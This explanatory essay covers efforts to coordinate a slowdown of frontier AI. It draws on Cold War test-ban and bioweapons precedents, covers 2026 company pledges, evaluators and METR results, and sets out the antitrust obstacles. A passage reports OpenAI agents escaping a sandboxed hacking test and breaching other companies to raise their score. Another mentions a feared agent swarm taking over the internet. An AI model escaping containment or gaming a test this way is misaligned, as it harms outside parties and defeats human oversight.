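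Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the United States did not ratify it until 1990. President Carter wanted a complete ban and thought a debate over a partial one would get in the way. Presidents Reagan and Bush opposed further limits. They said they were delaying because nobody could measure Soviet tests well enough, which led to a long dispute about the geology of the test sites.

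Seismologists estimate the power, or yield, of an explosion from the size of the tremor it causes:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the local rock

The United States had worked out A and B mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. American scientists knew about the problem. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. But in 1977 an Air Force advisory panel adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. On that basis the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations throughout the 1980s.

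Estimates at the time also had random error. They were accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured as legal, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600. A country that cheated could not count on the error favouring it, especially over repeated tests, and the Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this accuracy good enough. Combining independent methods could also reduce the error. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two give a combined factor of about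 1.5.

The obvious remedy was to calibrate the formula with Soviet explosions of known size. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only once both countries had ratified it. The United States would not ratify because the measurements were uncertain, and its refusal was part of the reason they stayed that way. Scientists outside government began this work in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations around the Kazakh site. In 1988 the two governments exchanged data, and each let the other measure one test on its own territory. The Reagan administration favoured measuring yield with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable at a speed that depends on the yield. At the Nevada test, the cables gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic instruments gave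 140. Neither government treated the test as a violation.

The two sides agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments for this. van der Vink and Paine, who wanted a complete test ban, argue that verification had mostly been a pretext. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Soviets really were testing above 150 kilotons and that Carter's officials had introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation. The Alaskan test counts against this, because the Americans knew its yield and the formula still gave a figure almost four times too high. In 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of many past tests, and Norwegian recordings of four of them agreed to within 30%. The sample is small and the yields came from the party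 under suspicion, but the correction is still much better supported than the charge of cheating.

So the limit seems to have held for 14 years without ratification. It had only two parties and restricted no important business. The parties also gave up little by complying, since they still carried out about 500 tests between them in that period, and more accurate missiles were making very large warheads less useful anyway. A fixed compute threshold may similarly lose its effect as methods improve.

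This precedent fits AI imperfectly because a training run produces no signal like the ground tremors that let other countries measure a bomb test. But foreign seismographs were not enough to settle the dispute. Governments also had to exchange data and let in each other's instruments, and AI developers could do the same with records of chips and electricity. The figures would not have to be very precise. Converting chips to FLOP introduces an error of a factor of two or three, which is not much worse than the accuracy that Nixon and Ford accepted. These methods apply only to data centres that a country is willing to open. Finding a secret one is more like detecting underground tests in 1963, a problem the negotiators gave up on.

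### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 the United States unexpectedly ended its biological weapons programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty that would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The final treaty banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, and any state could join. It took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference.

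The Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, several of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Many of the scientists worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the purpose of the expansion was to use genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war. When a Soviet delegate at Asilomar spoke of a scientific community undivided by politics, his government was already putting the technique under discussion to military use, whether or not he knew it.

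The decisive evidence came in October 1989, more than 14 years after the ban took effect, when the director of one of the main Soviet laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same military officials in charge. Russia agreed that year to give the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. The laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Western-funded programmes to convert Biopreparat's facilities to civilian work achieved more than accusations did, because they also let foreigners see inside the facilities.

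In terms of the repeated game, detection took more than 14 years and hardly any punishment followed. States have used the convention's complaint procedure only once, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Russia used it in 2022 to make a debunked accusation about laboratories in Ukraine.

A ban without inspections also leaves parties that comply unable to prove it. American agencies made this worse by using a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States had kept a secret programme after 1969. They ended the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not cause the Soviet decision, though the Soviet documents he obtained never mention it.

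The Soviet biological weapons programme was spread over dozens of sites, yet foreign governments had trouble exposing it because much of it looked like ordinary biology. Inference could similarly hide a forbidden training run. So although a frontier training run cannot be as small as a weapons laboratory can, its size may not be enough to expose it.

National leaders may have their own reasons to comply with an agreement, because dangerous AI could harm the country that builds it, but they may not control the people who work under them. Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and Yeltsin's promise to close the biological weapons programme had little effect on the people running it. An agreement between heads of government would need some way for them to check on their own agencies and companies as well as on each other.

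## The 2026 attempt by leading AI companies to slow down together

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, but most of what they proposed would begin only after governments acted or rivals joined in. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, stopped some of their own experiments before working out the rules.

### Warnings over the summer

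On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. It also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

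Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by operating software, had escaped from a locked environment during a test of their hacking skills. To get a better score on the test, they reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. Evidently a developer can stop quickly when it has its own reasons, though OpenAI's pause did not oblige anyone else to stop.

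The same month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the US government. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. It asks the government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but none of the signatories promised to slow anything. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

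One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement would help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the problem. Common knowledge can matter even without promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for instance, a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

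### Amodei's first essay and its welcome

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning about the threat to humanity. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and congressional elections were less than two months away.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents with similar motives but greater abilities could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

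He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about how dangerous models behave. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He thinks the risk could fall a great deal if slowing down gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, and they used that time for alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend).

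His plan had three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of them.
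- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The step on evaluators was the only one Anthropic could take by itself, and evaluators do not slow anything down. Amodei argues that they should come first because they make it possible to verify later promises about pace.

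*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) tracked the reaction to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the former xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier joint calls to slow down. At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, and none of the three named a speed or a date.

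Altman went a little further over the next few days, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying that OpenAI would have them too. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He had also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November.

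### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

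1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and in use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure that models do not hack into other systems or reach them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
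4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the companies committed to them either way.

Nothing in the accord limits how fast or how far a company may improve its models, so a developer could set up all four layers and train as quickly as before. The accord also creates no legal duties, and so no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, criticizes the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An outsider could probably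 find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but would have trouble telling whether the auditor is strict.

The list of signatories also has gaps. The main supplier of AI chips signed, but Amazon and Microsoft, which rent chips to leading developers, did not. No Chinese or European developer signed either.

### Evaluators in the companies' offices

Anthropic carried out its promise about evaluators within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with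 Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR publishes its own risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive material. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements that OpenAI reached in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

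METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, beginning on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal figures on training computation, test scores, staff numbers and the use of AI.

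METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR used its right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it contains.

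Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since such figures could help a rival. Evaluators checking a slowdown might need to redact less, because they could publish only whether the company had kept to an agreed limit.

### The second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On the same day Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Amodei outlined a law on frontier AI with five elements, some of which Lifland quotes at greater length:

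- *Risk assessments.* A company assesses the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
- *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
- *Embedded evaluators* at every frontier developer.
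- *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- *Pacing the frontier.* Amodei looks to blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

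He wants this law to be a minimum. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei also announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without being required to by law. As an experiment, it will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the quality of its alignment. He said no security incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

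Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to compare the two steps and, unlike Amodei, estimated that the 14-day wait would have the larger effect. If Anthropic kept to that wait as its research became increasingly automated, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

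Amodei counts the six weeks as time lost in the race. But Anthropic has delayed one pretraining run while continuing its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and its chips can be used for other work, including post-training. When the run begins in January, it may benefit from what the staff have learned.

Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's own version covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which models those are, when training has finished, and what counts as capabilities research. It could also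 spend the two-week wait on tests it would have run anyway.

### Who is bound, and who could tell

| Promise | Does it depend on others? | Could an outsider check it? | Cost of breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Yes, because the evaluators would notice losing access | Embarrassment, and less trust in the company's other promises |
| The accord's four layers | No, each signatory committed itself | Partly | No legal penalty |
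| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Only with access to internal records | Reputation; Anthropic can also end the experiment |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | Only with access to internal records | Reputation, and perhaps lawsuits if the announcement was false |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Yes, on a law | Yes, if the law gives inspectors access | Whatever the law provides |
| Common limits on pace | Yes, on rivals and probably on governments | Not until the companies agree on terms | Nothing yet |

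The promises a company can keep alone slow it least. A stricter commitment to wait, or a shared limit on pace, requires a law or an agreement that does not yet exist.

The pretraining delay shows how hard it is to check even a simple promise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether it might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its chips to post-training anyway. Another reader replied that after such a public statement, an employee would expose a sham. The firms that rent chips to Anthropic would not settle the question, since they would see busy chips in either case. An embedded evaluator with the training schedule could settle it, if Anthropic let the evaluator publish the answer.

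Anthropic has been a listed company since November, so its shareholders can sue over false statements that affect its share price. That may deter it from lying about what it has done, but it does not stop it from changing its mind. Investors do not seem to have objected much to the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), though they may have risen for other reasons.

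### Stopping when rivals do not

Amodei still rejects a halt. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that he believes safe development is possible, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This promise is unilateral, and only Anthropic can judge whether its condition has been met.

The companies' written safety policies also take rivals' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in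 February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the companies, rejects this reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He also thinks the 14-day wait is trivial. If six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that nobody can stop, and all progress stops during each wait, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström regards both assumptions as favourable to Anthropic. The second certainly is, since researchers can keep using the previous model, and Lifland's smaller estimates are probably closer to the truth. But Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and values the experiment as practice for a longer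 wait.

The LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by leaving the race to its rivals.

This argument has two weak points. First, any company can make the same argument about itself. If OpenAI's managers believe that they are the careful ones, they will carry on for the same reason, and the two companies will race each other out of mutual distrust. Second, the calculation assumes that stopping would not influence anyone else. Say the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if everyone slowed down (an invented figure). Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than about a 57% chance of getting the others to slow down too. Häggström belongs to a camp that wants companies to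 "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, and the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have also argued for this side, against Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA*. Neither the 14-day wait nor the six-week delay was big enough to test whether one company's example could have so large an effect.

Amodei thinks companies copy each other's good examples, which he calls a "race to the top." When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The spread of embedded evaluators fits his account, since Altman promised within days to copy them and OpenAI did so within about two months. But evaluators barely slow a company down, and it is less certain that rivals will also copy a waiting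 period, which would take away research time.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to rush. By Amodei's account, setting an example works best for the leading company, and a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies the acceleration. Small gestures may also backfire, since in Gan's model a little restraint by one lab can make the others speed up.

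### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that AI companies should not decide how fast they go. Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere. But he thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. In his view, Anthropic asks for rules that would make its rivals do what it already does, and would revise its proposals if they got in its way.

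Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse. He sees pay as part of the problem, and expects that evaluators who do the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for jobs there. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

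Later events address some of this criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models, and it told readers about the redactions. But it still works at Anthropic by invitation, and job offers could tempt its staff. Amodei's second essay, published after Karpf wrote, proposes giving the government power to block training and requiring a wait more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Karpf and Amodei both want the government to compel the companies, but they differ over how much the companies should shape the rules.

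David Sacks, a former Trump official, demanded nearly the opposite. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was either an election ploy or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company has shaped to its own advantage.

This is a reasonable test for steps a company can take alone. Altman conceded as much when he said OpenAI did not need to wait, and Anthropic's delay and waiting period are small steps of the kind Sacks asked for. The test is less reasonable for a common limit on pace, which no company can set alone and which competition law may forbid. Sacks and other technology figures also argued the same day that a slowdown would help China catch up, which, if true, gives companies a reason not to accept his dare.

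### Whether anyone has slowed down

The most direct evidence comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic and suggests acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4.

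METR is very unsure, but it guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, the feedback that Amodei wants to restrain is already happening at his company.

These figures average over a whole year, so they cannot rule out a slowdown that began in September. If Anthropic had halved its pace on the day of Amodei's first essay, its average for the year to the end of October would have fallen by only about 7%, far too little to notice in an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff also finished their work before Anthropic announced the waiting period or the pretraining delay.

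There is less evidence about the other companies. OpenAI paused training after the July breach, and RogerDearnaley claims that safety problems delayed it by roughly another six weeks in the autumn, but gives no supporting figures. No published measurement shows that any frontier developer has improved its models more slowly since September. Anthropic's postponed run is not due to begin until January, so the delay will not show up in a finished model until some time after that.

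## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Six days after Amodei published his first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI division of SpaceX), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. American antitrust (competition) law is strictest about deals between direct rivals, and an agreement among the leading developers to slow down would be one. The developers would face less legal risk if each slowed down separately, or if a law ordered all of them to.

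### The subscribers' complaint

The plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they hope to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country. They want a court order against the agreement and damages of three times what the subscribers lost.

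The plaintiffs say the companies made most of the deal on 12 September. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave that day as the acceptance. They allege that subscribers get less for their money because the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

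The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports and includes no internal documents. The essay said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and nobody has issued one. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

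That inference is weak, because careful companies also ask for legal protection when their plans are lawful, and Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which need not involve slowing anything. Lehane's remark may matter more, because it reveals private contacts whose content is unknown, and the plaintiffs can demand the documents if the judge lets the case proceed.

According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), the case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, and no judge had certified the class. The four plaintiffs need that certification before they can sue on behalf of other subscribers. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

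### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, though it normally does so only for plain cartels. Private parties harmed by a violation can sue.

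Judges condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed prices or divided up customers, the judge will not consider any justification. Judges assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

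Courts treat agreements to limit output like price fixing, because scarcity raises prices. An agreement to hold back quality affects buyers in much the same way, because they pay the same price for a worse product. It can also be profitable, since developers that trusted one another to hold back could cut their research budgets without losing customers. The law therefore has reason to distrust such an agreement even if nobody at these companies has that motive.

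The closest U.S. precedent is a 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled that year without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether an agreement to slow down a technology is illegal per se.

A judge might well use the rule of reason for AI, since courts usually condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well. The subscribers would then have to show that the four companies have power over a market. The companies could point to competition from Meta, or from the Chinese open-weight models close behind them. But this defence weakens as the slowdown becomes more effective, because an agreement that covers every developer who matters leaves customers with no other supplier.

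The weakest part of the subscribers' case is probably showing that they lost anything, since no published evidence yet shows that any of the four has slowed down. Even if the subscribers won, the damages might not cost the companies much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 million subscribers paying $20 a month lost 5% of the value of a year's subscription. Their loss would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling, which is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a week. A court order would harm a slowdown more than damages would, because the order could end it.

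### Agreeing, and merely doing the same thing

Companies may lawfully make the same decision at the same time, even while watching each other, provided each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because it described parallel behaviour but no facts suggesting an agreement. By this standard, Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed training run are legally safe, and would remain so if OpenAI independently copied them.

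The four companies have a good argument that they agreed on nothing. None of the three who answered Amodei named a speed or a date, and "Dario is right" could simply be an opinion. But an agreement doesn't require a signature or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor knew the others had received the same request and then went along with it. In 2016, a federal judge refused to dismiss a case in which passengers accused US airlines of using public remarks about "capacity discipline" to coordinate on offering fewer seats. The AI subscribers have mostly statements as evidence, though, whereas the plaintiffs in both of these cases could also point to changes in what the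 companies did.

A company can also face antitrust action for proposing an agreement that its rival never accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, took action against the advertising company Valassis. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the company's only rival the terms on which he would end a price war.

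This makes the law awkward for anyone trying to apply the repeated game. "We will wait 60 days if you will" is a sensible opening move in that game, but a lawyer would see it as an invitation to collude. Courts also treat it as a sign of conspiracy when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. The July statement by AI company employees describes slowing down in almost those terms, and the subscribers quote it against the companies.

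### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence similar to the one AI companies would naturally offer for a slowdown. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a job, and the society argued that such competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. Without considering whether this was true, the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

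That is very close to the argument for pacing, which also treats competition as a source of danger. Stronger evidence of a race to the bottom improves the policy case for a joint slowdown, but it also brings that case into more direct conflict with the 1978 decision.

One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the American business lobby, thinks the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from offsetting lost competition with safety benefits. The same expert worries that accepting safety as an excuse would mean accepting many other social goals too. Others in the survey expect the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation. Both views can be right, because the rule leaves room for safety measures that make competition work better, such as a test that helps customers compare models, but little room for measures whose benefit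 comes from competing less. No court has yet heard the argument about a possible catastrophe. A judge might hesitate to order companies to speed up, but the companies would be unwise to count on that.

### From shared findings to a joint cap

Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, and a warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive is similar. The risk grows if the findings reveal launch dates or training plans. This complicates verification, because a monitor needs computing figures that competitors should not share with one another. An outside monitor that reported only whether each company complied would avoid this problem, but it would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

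Common testing standards are usually lawful too, if companies remain free to ignore them and nobody rigs the process of setting them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe. The plastic pipe lost by four votes, and a jury later found Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, liable. A standard becomes legally riskier when companies also promise not to release any model that fails the test, because the test then controls what customers can buy.

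Developers might go further and agree on a shared trigger for delay, for example that any model able to break into well-defended networks must wait 60 days before release. They could argue that the wait is a minor but necessary part of a legitimate joint safety project. That argument would be more convincing if the wait were short, addressed a specific danger, and ended once the developer had fixed the problem. Each company could instead write and publish its own trigger that applies regardless of what rivals do, which is much safer legally but gives no assurance that the others will wait.

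A joint cap on capability is the legally riskiest of these, because it limits the quality of what competitors sell whether or not a given model has shown a problem. Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, comes close to such a cap if no government is involved. Their company was already a defendant in the subscribers' suit when they made the proposal.

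### An exemption, supervised talks or a law

Congress could remedy this by exempting the companies from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

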